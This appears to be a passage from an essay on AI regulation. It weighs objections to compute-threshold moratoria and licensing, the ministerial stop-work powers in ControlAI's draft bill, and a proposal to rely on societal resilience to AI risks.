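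ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, called the Sanders–Casar bill a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection is much stronger against a moratorium that starts at 10²⁵ operations than against a ban on superintelligence alone, because the lower threshold would stop work on successors to systems that doctors and scientists already use. ControlAI's draft is meant to limit this loss by keeping precautions in proportion to the danger, but its restrictions on hacking skills might still hold back useful coding tools.

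Strict rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A licence fee of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it could bankrupt a start-up. A cap on computation, by contrast, restrains the biggest developers first and barely affects anyone else. People who worry about entrenched incumbents therefore have a reason to prefer caps to licences.

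Regulators can abuse power too. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law. The order would have to include the supporting evidence, and each renewal would require a statement to Parliament, so this isn't the unchecked power that Pettit describes. But a government could still threaten a company with such an order to gain control of its technology. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the real danger is the people who control AI.

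In a November 2026 essay, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an alternative to both strict limits and the status quo. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

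Resilience has a great advantage over a ban because it needs no agreement with China and no definition of superintelligence. A hospital that can restore its computers within an hour is safer from criminals, hostile states and runaway AI. Resilience also protects people from systems that a treaty failed to stop. But organisations change slowly, as the three authors emphasise, and AI may find weaknesses faster than hospitals can repair them. No hospital could recover from an existential catastrophe, so resilience can replace strict limits only if the first serious failures are small enough to learn from.
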